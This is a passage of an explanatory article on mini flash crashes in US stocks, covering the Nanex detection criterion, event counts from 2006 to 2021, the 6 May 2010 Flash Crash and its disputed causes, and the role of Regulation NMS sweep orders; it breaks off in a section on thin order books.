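# Mini flash crashes as possible precursors of larger algorithmic market failures

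## What is a mini flash crash, and what happened on 6 May 2010?

A mini flash crash is an extreme move, down or up, in the price of a single stock that lasts no more than about a second and a half. The price then usually returns close to where it began. Researchers have counted more than 18,000 of these events in US market data from 2006 to 2011. In a much larger failure on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US stock indices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and rebounded as quickly, according to Biesenbach and Cipriani's *The Flash Crash, Two Years On* (2012), and some individual stocks swung far more widely. The small events resembled the large one, and thousands of them came before it. People who study failures of AI systems also have to judge whether a minor incident points to a serious one.

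### How an exchange matches buyers and sellers

A stock exchange keeps an order book for each stock, listing the orders waiting to trade at each price. Orders to buy are called bids, and orders to sell are called offers. The orders in the book are limit orders, which are instructions to trade a certain number of shares at a stated price or better. Here is a small invented order book.

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
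|---|---|---|
| Offer | $20.06 | 400 |
| Offer | $20.03 | 500 |
| Offer | $20.02 | 300 |
| Bid | $20.00 | 300 |
| Bid | $19.99 | 200 |
| Bid | $19.95 | 300 |
| Bid | $19.80 | 400 |
| Bid | $19.50 | 500 |

The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best offer, here two cents. A trader who does not want to wait sends a market order, which trades at once at the best prices in the book. A market order to sell 200 shares trades at $20.00 and leaves the price unchanged. A market order to sell 1,000 shares uses up the first three bids and half of the fourth. The last shares sell for $19.80, so the price has dropped 1% although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

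Liquidity is the amount that people can trade at once without moving the price much. If every bid in the table were ten times larger, the order for 1,000 shares would trade entirely at $20.00. Liquidity can also vanish without a large order. If the traders bidding $19.99, $19.95 and $19.80 cancel, a sale of 400 shares pushes the price down to $19.50, a fall of 2.5%. A sudden drop can therefore come from an order that is too big for the book or from an ordinary order that arrives after traders have cancelled their bids, and the traded prices may look much the same in both cases.

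Market makers are firms that keep both a bid and an offer in the book and earn the spread when others trade with them. A market maker that keeps buying as a price falls ends up with stock worth less than it paid, so these firms cap how much they hold, and their programs stop trading when prices or losses pass set limits. High-frequency traders (HFTs) are firms whose programs trade very often, within fractions of a second, and hold positions only briefly. Many act as market makers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues point out in *The Flash Crash* that firms with no formal duty to keep trading have increasingly taken over this role as markets have become electronic.

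### The Nanex criterion

Nanex, a US company that sells market data, was the first to identify mini flash crashes and wrote the usual rule for finding them. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, give it in full. A fall in a stock's price qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- the price ticks down at least ten times before it ticks up;
- all of those changes happen within 1.5 seconds;
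- the total change is more than 0.8%.

A mini flash "crash" can also be a rise in price that meets the same conditions with the direction reversed. The 1% drop in the hypothetical order book would not count, because the price ticked down only three times.

A clear example of a mini flash crash occurred in Goldman Sachs shares on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) on 7 October 2008, during the financial crisis. The price fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately recovered. The fall involved 58 trades and 86,000 shares, worth roughly $10 million. All but the first trade were marked as intermarket sweep orders, which can trade through one exchange's book while better prices remain on others. In the four volatile months that Golub and colleagues studied, the average event, excluding penny stocks, moved the price by 2.45%, and such events typically took 413 milliseconds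 and about 19 trades. The Goldman Sachs fall was smaller than average but involved about three times as many trades.

The rule has stayed in use. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, rebuilt Nanex's detection program to study how high-frequency traders behave on Nasdaq. Its three conditions cover only the direction, speed and size of a price move. They do not require the price to reverse or the move to have a particular cause, so a move caused by a mistyped order or a burst of cancelled bids can qualify.

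### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash involved both stocks, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees, and futures, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees. The staffs of the two regulators published a joint report at the end of September 2010. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, explained its findings in two speeches.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract was worth a little over $50,000 at the time. Stock prices tend to follow E-mini prices, so *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) treats the E-mini as the crash's epicentre.

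Stocks had been falling for most of the day on worries about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the S&P 500 was down 3%, according to Berman (2011), in *Market Structure*. The E-mini's order book had also been thinning. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, reported bids for about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, and 15,000 by 2:40. Traders had little chance of noticing, because the CME published only the ten price levels on either side of the last trade, the bids closest to the current price held steady, and the spread stayed narrow.

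At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which Aldrich and colleagues identify as Waddell & Reed, started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in stocks it already held. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no price limit and no minimum time, so it would sell faster whenever volume rose, whatever the reason.

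HFTs and other short-term traders bought the first contracts, along with longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs. An arbitrageur buys whichever of two linked products is cheaper and sells the other. Arbitrageurs bought falling E-minis and sold stocks, or shares in funds that track the index, which spread the fall from Chicago to the stock market. The HFTs soon began to sell what they had bought, much of it to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators' staffs called this "hot potato" trading. It raised the volume, which the mutual fund's program used to set its selling pace.

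By 2:45:28 the mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and bids for fewer than 1,050 remained in the book, under 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the CME then halted trades in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading restarted, the price steadied and then began to climb. The program sold its other 40,000 contracts by 2:51, while the market was rising. That was more than it had sold during the fall, in less than half the time. The size of the order therefore cannot explain the crash alone, and the supply of buyers at each moment mattered at least as much.

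Individual stocks had their worst minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. The speed of the fall had triggered automatic stops in many market makers' systems. The SEC's staff interviewed these firms over the summer, and Berman reported that prices had moved too fast for them to tell a real fall from a fault in their data. They could not trade on bad data, and they were reluctant to trade even if the data was good. Some offered worse prices and others left the market. Market makers withdrew their quotes from more than 300 securities, and 70% of those were exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks and represent a basket of other assets. A firm can price such a fund only if it trusts the prices of everything in the basket.

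Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders, which small investors leave with a broker to sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. With the real bids gone, these orders were matched with bids far below the market price. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble was down 36% at its lowest point. Berman found the minute before that low harder to understand. The stock was down 23%, and about $25 million of buying at that price would have absorbed the shares sold in the next minute, but no buyer came forward in time.

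Most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3:00. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, later cancelled them. Berman described the afternoon as two liquidity crises, one in the E-mini and a second in individual stocks, and called the sudden disappearance of liquidity the most alarming part of the stock-market crash.

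### The dispute over the cause

In the regulators' account, the mutual fund's order was the trigger that started the crash, and the thin order book, the trading among HFTs and the market makers' retreat were amplifiers that made it larger. Critics have disputed each part of that account.

Nanex disputed that the mutual fund's program triggered the crash. It looked at the fund's trades and concluded that the program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it supplied liquidity rather than draining it. That conflicts with a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund company's records and found that half of its orders were market orders. Nanex also said that most of the sales came after the price had bottomed out, which is correct, since the program sold 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts then. But the earlier sales were large for the market. Kirilenko and colleagues classified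 every account in the E-mini and found that the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. The program sold 35,000 before the halt, so others had to buy the rest, and longer-term buyers arrived too slowly.

The role of HFTs is harder to settle. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it and found that the relationship between HFTs' buying and selling and price movements did not change as the market fell, whereas traditional market makers did change their behaviour. This is evidence against the idea that HFT programs malfunctioned, but a strategy that works on a quiet day can still add to a fall when everyone else is leaving the market. Berman reported that 17 HFTs accounted for 40% to 50% of the money traded in the stock market that day. They sold more and more aggressively in the 15 minutes before 2:45 and traded much less afterwards.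 He concluded that they had not directly caused the wave of selling but had traded along with it as prices fell. In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, Varma questioned the "hot potato" label, asking why these firms finished those 14 seconds with 200 more contracts if they were desperate to get rid of them.

Nanex attributed the crash mainly to late data. The public feed that gathers quotes from all the exchanges was showing NYSE prices with a delay, by as much as 24 seconds according to Nanex's figures in Chief Investment Officer's *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash*. Benefits Canada's *Did Order Stuffing Cause Flash Crash?* explains the theory that, because prices were falling, the delayed quotes made stocks appear to fetch slightly more on the NYSE than elsewhere, so sell orders rushed there and clogged it. The firms that the SEC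 interviewed mostly relied on faster private feeds and told its staff that the delays had not been much of a problem for trading individual stocks. The staff also found that liquidity drained from the E-mini before it drained from stocks, which makes it harder to argue that late stock quotes triggered the crash.

They may still have amplified the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found a separate delay in the public reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund, which began to grow almost exactly when the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late trades began to be labelled as late, and the recovery followed immediately. The researchers could not say whether the delay had frightened traders away or was just a by-product of the frantic trading, and they called their evidence on this preliminary.

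In April 2015, five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader working in Britain, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini book, at least three or four price levels away from the best offer, where others could see them but were unlikely to trade with them. On 6 May it ran for more than two hours before the plunge. The orders came to about $200 million, between 20% and 29% of all sell orders at the time, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015). James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, said that investigators had the complete order book but never looked for spoofing in it.

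Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 and admitted to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016). His plea establishes what he did, but it is weak evidence of how much he moved the market. Aldrich and colleagues tested the effect directly by measuring how well an excess of sell orders deep in the book predicts the next price changes, and found almost no relationship. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the mutual fund's order, arriving when traders were already nervous, was enough to explain it. They also conceded that nobody can rule out that a trading program reacted to those deep orders, because the code that firms were running that day is not public.

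None of these accounts gives a role to the brief collapses in single stocks that had been happening for years. Golub and colleagues call mini flash crashes scaled-down versions of the May 2010 crash, and the two look similar on a price chart. But the Goldman Sachs fall involved one stock on one exchange for less than half a second, while the May crash spread from futures to hundreds of securities and lasted for many minutes. The public heard about mini flash crashes only in late 2010, when Nanex found them by going back through the data after the large crash. That leaves the question of whether the small events were a warning of the large one.

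## How many mini flash crashes were there, and when?

About 90% of the known mini flash crashes happened before 2010. Their number peaked in October 2008, nineteen months before the May 2010 crash, and there were less than a quarter as many in 2010 as in 2008.

### The main count

The best-known count is 18,520, from *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012). They counted events that met the Nanex criterion in price records, timed to the millisecond, for many stocks on several exchanges. The records run from 3 January 2006 to 3 February 2011, according to *Mini Flash Crashes* (Laly and Petitjean, 2019). Eric Hunsader, the founder of Nanex, co-wrote the 2012 paper.

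That period had 1,282 trading days, so the average was 14.4 events a day across the whole market. Johnson and colleagues wrote that there was more than one a day, which greatly understates the rate. Desagre and colleagues put it at about 15. Several thousand stocks were listed, so a typical stock still had less than one event a year.

The number of mini flash crashes varied widely from year to year. *A Taxonomy of Mini Flash Crashes* (Nokerman, 2015) reproduces the yearly totals that Nanex published for all listed US stocks. The figure for early 2011 comes from a newspaper report quoted in Physics of Finance's *Millisecond mayhem* (2011). The daily averages in the last column are the totals divided by the number of trading days.

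| Period | Falls | Rises | Total | Average per trading day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 254 | 208 | 462 | 2 |
| 2007 | 2,576 | 2,456 | 5,032 | 20 |
| 2008 | 4,065 | 4,354 | 8,419 | 33 |
| 2009 | 1,462 | 1,253 | 2,715 | 11 |
| 2010 | 1,041 | 777 | 1,818 | 7 |
| 1 January to 3 February 2011 | – | – | 139 | 6 |

The 2010 figure may be incomplete. Nokerman labels it "November", while the newspaper gave the same number for the whole year.

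The totals add up to 18,585, only 65 more than Johnson and colleagues found. Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 events and described them as 27.75% of all those reported for 2006 to 2011, which again implies a total of about 18,520. These counts all appear to rest on Nanex's data, so a flaw in Nanex's detection would affect them all.

There is some evidence of such a flaw. In 2011 Golub and Keane checked each event on Nanex's list against trade records from another supplier, Wharton Research Data Services. As Nokerman recounts, only 5,001 of the 9,048 rises and 4,765 of the 9,398 falls met all three conditions. Most of the others lacked the required ten price changes in one direction. Two suppliers can record the same burst of trades differently, so some of these failures may not be Nanex's mistakes. Still, a strict count might be closer to 10,000 than to 18,000. If a similar share failed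 each year, the counts in the table would be about half as large but follow the same pattern over time.

### The peak in autumn 2008

Golub and colleagues counted mini flash crashes in three months of autumn 2008 and in May 2010. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the worst weeks of the financial crisis followed.

| Month | Falls | Rises | Total | Average per trading day | Average price change |
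|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 531 | 527 | 1,058 | 50 | 2.69% |
| October 2008 | 1,210 | 1,709 | 2,919 | 127 | 2.14% |
| November 2008 | 335 | 337 | 672 | 35 | 2.17% |
| May 2010 | 304 | 187 | 491 | 25 | 4.12% |

Sixteen percent of the events in the five years happened in October 2008. Stocks fell steeply that month, but sudden rises outnumbered sudden falls by about 500. The events were more closely associated with volatility, meaning large price swings in either direction, than with falling prices.

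In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) found the same peak using the New York Stock Exchange's database of trades and quotes, so their count does not depend on Nanex's list. They counted 5,529 events among 478 S&P 500 companies that traded throughout 2007 and 2008, with a steep increase in September and October 2008. In 53.5% of the events, the price rose rather than fell.

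Volatility cannot explain the whole series, though. Stocks were much more volatile in 2009 than in 2007, but Nanex counted only about half as many events in 2009. The elevenfold jump from 2006 to 2007 is also too large for the start of the financial crisis alone to explain. A new set of SEC trading rules, Regulation NMS, took effect in stages during 2007, and Golub and colleagues attribute most of the events they studied to one of those rules.

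### Which stocks, and at what times

Nearly half of the events that Braun and colleagues found were in financial companies. The 77 financial companies in their sample had 2,568 events, an average of 33 each over the two years. The average was 14 for energy companies and 3 for makers of everyday goods such as food and household products. The events were also unevenly distributed among the financial companies. The bank Morgan Stanley had 717, or 13% of the total for all 478 companies. In the larger Nanex data, Johnson and colleagues found that the ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions.

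Financial companies were at the centre of the crisis, so their shares were more likely than most to swing. A thin order book also made events more likely. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple had nine. Braun and colleagues compared typical order books for the two stocks and found many empty price levels in Goldman's, while Apple's had orders at almost every price.

About 1,000 of the 5,529 mini flash crashes occurred in the same second as at least one other. Of the seconds with at least one event, 9% had two or more. The largest group was at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, when there were eight sudden falls in the shares of six energy companies. Three of the eight were in Valero Energy, on three different exchanges. Most mini flash crashes were events in a single stock, as they are usually described.

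Mini flash crashes cluster near the opening and close of trading. Laly and Petitjean report that Golub and Keane found this pattern for both rises and falls. Prices are most volatile at those times, and buy and sell orders are most often out of balance.

### The months around May 2010

May 2010 had 491 events, far fewer than any month from September to November 2008 and not many more than the average of 419 for the other 21 months of 2007 and 2008. Golub and colleagues said they had picked the months with the most events, but with an average that high, some of those 21 months probably had more than 491. They may have included May 2010 because the Flash Crash happened that month.

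May 2010 had about four times as many mini flash crashes as an average month in the rest of that year. The other months had 1,327 in total, or roughly 120 to 140 a month, depending on whether Nanex's total includes December.

It is uncertain how many of the 491 events fell on 6 May, because Golub and colleagues plotted daily counts from 2006 to 2011 but gave no figure for that date. If the other 19 trading days of May had about six events each, like the rest of the year, 6 May would have had around 380. This is a rough upper estimate, and the true number is probably lower because markets stayed volatile for the rest of the month.

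The direction and size of the May events also suggest that many of them happened during the crash. Falls were 62% of the total, compared with 45% in the three months of 2008, and the average price change was nearly twice as large. Market makers had withdrawn their bids for some minutes of the crash, which would make falls more common and price changes larger. This evidence is indirect, since a few very large moves could also raise the average.

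Golub and colleagues gave no monthly totals for January to April 2010 either, but their yearly figures put an upper limit on the rate. Even if every event of 2010 outside May had happened in those four months, the rate would have been 16 a day, half the average for 2008 and lower than the average for 2007. The real rate must have been lower, because the events continued after May. Mini flash crashes were therefore less common in the months before the crash than two years earlier. The figures cannot rule out a brief increase in the last days or weeks before 6 May.

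Mini flash crashes continued after the crash, at about six a day in early 2011. Some were very large. On 27 September 2010, shares of Progress Energy, a utility with 11,000 employees, fell 90% within a second and then recovered, as Laly and Petitjean describe. On 2 May 2011, shares of the healthcare company Abbott Laboratories jumped from $50 to more than $250 in less than a second in after-hours trading, according to the report quoted in Physics of Finance. The Abbott trades were later cancelled.

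In 2017, *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reported about a dozen mini flash crashes a day in US stocks and noted that many market participants had stopped tracking them because they were so frequent. That would be twice the rate of early 2011. But the figure comes from an earlier source and no yearly series supports it, so it is weak evidence that mini flash crashes had become more common again.

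### Comparing 2014 and 2021 with the crisis years

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied the Nanex criterion to 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from American Airlines, which had 444 events on 28 January 2021 during a short squeeze. Traders who had bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares had to buy them back as the price rose, which pushed it up further. The busiest day of 2014 had only 33 events across all 100 stocks. Without the 444 American Airlines events, the 2021 total is 1,017, still nearly double that for 2014.

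The samples behind these numbers and the earlier ones differ too much to show a single trend from 2006 to 2021.

| Study | Stocks | Period | Precision of recorded times | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Many stocks, several exchanges | January 2006 to February 2011 | 1 millisecond | 18,520 |
| Golub and colleagues | All US stocks | Four volatile months | 25 milliseconds | 5,140 |
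| Braun and colleagues | 478 large companies | 2007 and 2008 | 1 second | 5,529 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 heavily traded stocks | 2014 | 1 millisecond | 526 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 heavily traded stocks | 2021 | 1 nanosecond | 1,461 |

The choice of stocks probably matters most. Heavily traded stocks have full order books, so a sample of them should have fewer events per stock than the whole market. The 526 events of 2014 therefore can't be scaled up to all US stocks, and the gap between 18,520 and 526 doesn't show that the problem had nearly disappeared. Dividing by the number of stocks gives a fairer comparison. Braun and colleagues found an average of 5.8 events per company per year in 2007 and 2008. Henrichs and colleagues found 5.3 per stock in 2014 and 14.6 in 2021, or 10.2 without the American Airlines episode. By this measure, the events had not become rarer in large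 stocks, although 2007 and 2008 included a financial crisis and 2014 was calm.

Even the 2014 and 2021 samples differ slightly, with 81 stocks in common. Henrichs and colleagues also included trading outside regular market hours, and found many events shortly after the 4 p.m. close. Desagre and colleagues looked only at trading between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., so they would have missed those events.

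The crisis-era study by Braun and colleagues used trade times recorded only to the second. Most mini flash crashes are over well within a second, since Johnson and colleagues found about ten times as many events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as events lasting 900 to 1,000. Braun and colleagues had to spread the trades in each second evenly across it, and in practice their time limit was two seconds instead of 1.5. The longer limit probably made little difference to their count. When Henrichs and colleagues applied both limits to their own data, the two-second limit added 11% to the count for 2014 and 7% to the count for 2021, which is small compared with the differences between years.

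Researchers also treat exchanges differently. If they search each exchange separately, a fall in one stock can count several times, as the three simultaneous falls in Valero did. Desagre and colleagues merged the trades from all exchanges before searching. In merged records, one trade at the normal price on a second exchange can interrupt a run of ten falling prices on the first, so the same fall might not count at all.

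### Other definitions and a longer series

All of these studies use some version of the Nanex criterion, whose limits are somewhat arbitrary. In just under four seconds on 11 October 2011, a security with the ticker AMJ fell from $34.90 to $32.61 and recovered. Nanex called this the best example of a mini flash crash, but it lasted too long to meet Nanex's own time limit. Laly and Petitjean therefore extended the limit to 2.5 seconds.

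Other definitions give very different counts. Brogaard and colleagues counted the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price changes in 40 large Nasdaq stocks in 2008 and 2009. According to Desagre and colleagues, this produced 45,200 events, with a median price change of only 0.436%. Such a count cannot measure whether extreme moves became more common over the whole period, because one interval in every thousand qualifies however calm or volatile the market is. Aquilina and colleagues found only 40 events in British stocks between January 2014 and June 2015. They required unusually heavy trading and a price change of at least 1%, at least half of which had to reverse within 30 minutes.

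The method of identifying price shocks affects findings about how high-frequency trading firms (HFTs) behave, as well as the totals. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025) found that the method was critical to their HFT results in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, and urged regulators not to draw hasty conclusions.

*Market Quality Breakdowns in Equities* (Gao and Mizrach, 2013) covers a longer period, 1993 to 2011, and uses another definition. It counts breakdowns, which are extreme price falls that reverse during the same trading day. These can last much longer than 1.5 seconds, and the May 2010 crash itself produced many of them. On an average day, 0.64% of stocks, or roughly one in 150, had a breakdown. Breakdowns occurred in every year of the study, and 2010 did not have an unusually large number, according to a summary by Encyclopedia.pub.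 The series begins well before high-frequency trading became common, so such falls are not purely a product of it.

In the published version, Gao and Mizrach (2016) extended the data to 2013 and reported a higher average of 1.03%, with only 0.34% for 2010 to 2013. Adding two years with few breakdowns cannot raise the average, so they must also have changed how they measured or selected the events. In both versions, breakdowns became significantly less common after Regulation NMS and were below average from 2010 on.

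Nanex's count rose elevenfold in 2007, the year those rules took effect. The two findings can both be true, because larger falls that take minutes or hours to reverse may have become rarer while very brief ones became more common. Both series were also lower around 2010 than during the financial crisis, so the May 2010 crash was not the peak of a rising trend on either measure.

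## How can one order collapse a stock's price within a second?

A single sell order can push a stock down by more than 1% in a fraction of a second if it trades only with the bids on one exchange and those bids are few and far apart. Other exchanges may have better bids even then. The SEC rules that took effect in 2007, the year mini flash crashes suddenly became common, protect only some of those better bids.

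### What Regulation NMS protects

A US stock trades on many exchanges, and each keeps its own order book. In 2005, US stocks traded on eight exchanges and on Nasdaq, which became an exchange in 2006. By June 2026, there were 17 exchanges. The SEC adopted Regulation NMS in 2005 partly to make these separate order books work more like one market.

Rule 611, the central provision of Regulation NMS, concerns trade-throughs, which happen when one exchange fills an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) explains that exchanges must have procedures to prevent trade-throughs of "protected" quotes. Only the best bid and the best offer on each exchange are protected. If an exchange has bids for 300 shares at $20.00 and 400 shares at $19.99, other exchanges must respect the first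 bid but can ignore the second.

The rule has nine exceptions, and two of the most important involve intermarket sweep orders (ISOs). A sweep order is a limit order marked so that an exchange can fill it immediately, without checking prices elsewhere. The sender must simultaneously send other orders for the full displayed size of every protected quote with a better price. The SEC gives the example of a trader with a large block of shares to sell who wants to reach a big bid below the best price. Sweep orders let the trader take the best bids everywhere and the big bid at the same time.

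### An example with two exchanges

Suppose that two exchanges have these bids for the same stock.

| Price level | Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (protected) | 200 shares at $20.00 | 300 shares at $20.00 |
| 2 | 100 shares at $19.98 | 400 shares at $19.99 |
| 3 | 200 shares at $19.90 | 500 shares at $19.98 |
| 4 | 200 shares at $19.80 | 500 shares at $19.97 |
| 5 | 300 shares at $19.70 | 600 shares at $19.96 |

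A trader wants to sell 1,300 shares immediately, at any price down to $19.70, and splits the order into two sweep orders:

1. The first, for 300 shares, goes to exchange B and takes its whole protected bid at $20.00. This satisfies Rule 611.
2. The second, for 1,000 shares, goes to exchange A and takes every bid in the table, ending with 300 shares at $19.70.

The price on exchange A has dropped by $0.30, or 1.5%. Exchange B still has bids for 2,000 shares at $19.96 or better. If the trader had sold to the highest bidders on both exchanges, the last shares would have gone for $19.98, a fall of 0.1%. The sweep raised $25,848 instead of $25,988, so it cost the trader $140, or about 11 cents a share.

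A trader might accept that cost for the sake of speed, since the other bids on exchange B could disappear before an order reached them. Golub and colleagues are unsympathetic, pointing out that every sweep order has a limit price, so its sender knows it may trade far from the market price.

On a price chart, one large order can look like a burst of selling because the exchange records a separate trade for each bid the order fills. An order that fills 20 small bids produces 20 trades. The example has too few price levels to meet the Nanex criterion, but a single order could meet it if the book had ten or more lower levels.

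If there are few bids below the best one, sweep orders can drive a price almost to zero. BATS, which ran one of the largest US exchanges, began selling its own shares to the public on 23 March 2012. They started trading at $15.25. Within 1.5 seconds, a series of sweep orders on Nasdaq drove the price to $0.0002, and BATS withdrew the shares that day.

Ordinary orders can cause the same kind of fall when exchanges route them automatically. Suppose the $20.00 bid on exchange A is gone, and a market order to sell 1,100 shares arrives there. Exchange B has the better price, so exchange A forwards 300 shares to it, then fills the other 800 from its own book. Exchange A's price drops from $19.98 to $19.70, even though exchange B still has bids at $19.99.

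Researchers disagree about whether the rules allow that last step. According to Laly and Petitjean, exchange A has to wait for exchange B to display its next bid before filling the rest of the order. Golub and colleagues say exchange A can fill the rest immediately. The SEC's description of the exceptions supports Golub and colleagues, because an exchange may trade at any price if it simultaneously sends sweep orders to the protected quotes with better prices.

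### How many events began with a sweep order

Public trade records mark the trades that came from sweep orders. Golub and colleagues used these marks to classify the 5,140 mini flash crashes in the four volatile months they studied.

The study counted an event as started by a sweep order if all its trades had the sweep-order mark. The first few trades could be unmarked if their prices were within the range of the best quotes across all exchanges during the previous second, because those trades might just have been clearing the protected quotes.

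An event counted as started by automatic routing if all its trades, except possibly the first few, were ordinary. Earlier trades also had to have used up the orders at the best price on every exchange showing that price.

| Start of the event | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep order | 3,488 | 67.85% |
| Automatic routing | 238 | 4.64% |
| Unclassified | 1,414 | 27.51% |

Sweep orders started 67% of the mini flash crashes in May 2010, close to the 68% in September 2008 and 66% in October 2008. The mini flash crashes around the May 2010 crash therefore seem to have started in much the same way as those of the financial crisis.

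On average, 87% of the trades in an event were sweeps. For comparison, Golub and colleagues cite Wood, Upson and McInish, who found that sweeps made up 32% of trading volume on 6 May 2010. The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of trades and the other a share of volume, but sweeps were clearly far more common in mini flash crashes than in ordinary trading. Wood and colleagues also found that sweeps accounted for more than half of the variance in prices on 6 May.

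The classification doesn't establish that a single order caused each event, because several traders can send sweep orders in the same second. Some traders on Nasdaq could respond to a new quote in two or three milliseconds, so they had time to add their own orders during an average event, which lasted 413 milliseconds. Delays in the public data feed may have made some events look longer than they were, but many of the 3,488 events probably involved more than one order. Some may have involved programs reacting to each other.

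Golub and colleagues suspected that high-frequency traders sent the sweep orders. They ruled out ordinary investors and typical institutions because only brokers and traders with special access can send such orders. This is weak evidence, because a broker can send a sweep order for a client. Laly and Petitjean note that the SEC created the sweep-order exception for institutions that wanted to trade large orders quickly.

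### Whether the rule is to blame

Golub and colleagues concluded that regulation and the splitting of trading among many exchanges were the main causes of mini flash crashes. Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a rule could be responsible, because rises and falls were about equally common and a rule that restricts trading in one direction should produce mostly one or the other. But Rule 611 treats bids and offers alike, so their argument doesn't apply to it. The timing of the jump in Nanex's count also fits a regulatory cause.

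Mini flash crashes also happen when the rule is not in force. It applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and Henrichs and colleagues found many crashes shortly after 4 p.m. At that hour even the best price is unprotected, so an ordinary order can run through one exchange's book. Mini flash crashes therefore do not require the sweep exception.

Evidence from Europe also weakens the case against many exchanges. Laly and Petitjean describe a study by Félez-Viñas of stocks in the main Spanish and Italian indices. She found that splitting trading among more venues made mini flash crashes rarer and recoveries faster, although small stocks benefited least. She counted only crashes that reversed by at least 90% within five minutes, so her result may not hold for longer-lasting falls.

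Protecting every bid in every order book would prevent the fall in the two-exchange example. Golub and colleagues thought this would be too costly and complicated, partly because traders might cancel the deeper bids before an order reached them. They suggested that regulators take action against traders whose sweep orders cause mini flash crashes, and consider banning sweep orders altogether.

On 11 June 2026 the SEC instead proposed to remove the existing protection by rescinding Rule 611 (*Regulation NMS Reforms*, 2026). It argues that the rule has raised costs and spread trading across too many exchanges. It also considers the rule no longer necessary, because markets are fast and well connected and brokers must still seek the best available terms for their customers. In October, Gayed reported in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) that a senior SEC official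 expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027.

Ending the rule would remove protection from the best bids and still leave the deeper ones unprotected. The trader in the example could then sell 1,000 shares on exchange A and ignore even the $20.00 bid on exchange B. But some commenters told the SEC that the rule keeps unneeded exchanges in business. If some of those closed, the remaining order books might be fuller and harder for one order to exhaust.

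### The large-order test

Braun and colleagues tested whether single orders could explain the 5,529 events they found in 2007 and 2008. They looked for the largest drop in the best bid between consecutive quotes during each fall, and the largest jump in the best offer during each rise. They reasoned that a big change in a single step must come from one order that was large relative to the order book, while a series of small steps would suggest many small orders, which only computer programs could send so quickly.

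| Largest single change in the best quote | Falls | Rises |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5% | 57% | 60% |
| At least 0.8% | 40% | 45% |

In at least two-fifths of the events, a single step met the Nanex criterion's threshold for the price change. Braun and colleagues concluded that any trader, including a human, could have caused many of these events, so high-frequency trading was not necessarily responsible.

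Laly and Petitjean write in their summary that the result suggests human traders caused most mini flash crashes. The test can't show that, because programs also send large orders and the data don't identify who sent each one.

The 0.5% threshold is also rather low, at only about a third of the average fall (1.39%) or rise (1.53%). The figures for 0.8% are better evidence that one order caused most of the price change. Even then, the best bid can drop in a single step because traders cancelled their bids, without any large sale.

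The test is also limited because times were recorded only to the second, and Braun and colleagues called for repeating it with millisecond timestamps.

Henrichs and colleagues later did this with data from 2014 and 2021. Across all the years, including 2007 and 2008, 40% to 62% of events had a quote change of more than 0.5%. Imprecise timestamps therefore don't fully explain the large single steps. But the more precise data also showed that these steps came after the event had begun, so they may not have started it.

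### Thin order books before the event

An order for a small number of shares can still be large relative to the order book if few bids are left. To see whether big orders or thin books were responsible, Henrichs and colleagues added up the shares traded from the start of each event until the price had moved 0.8%. They compared this volume with the largest change in the best quote.

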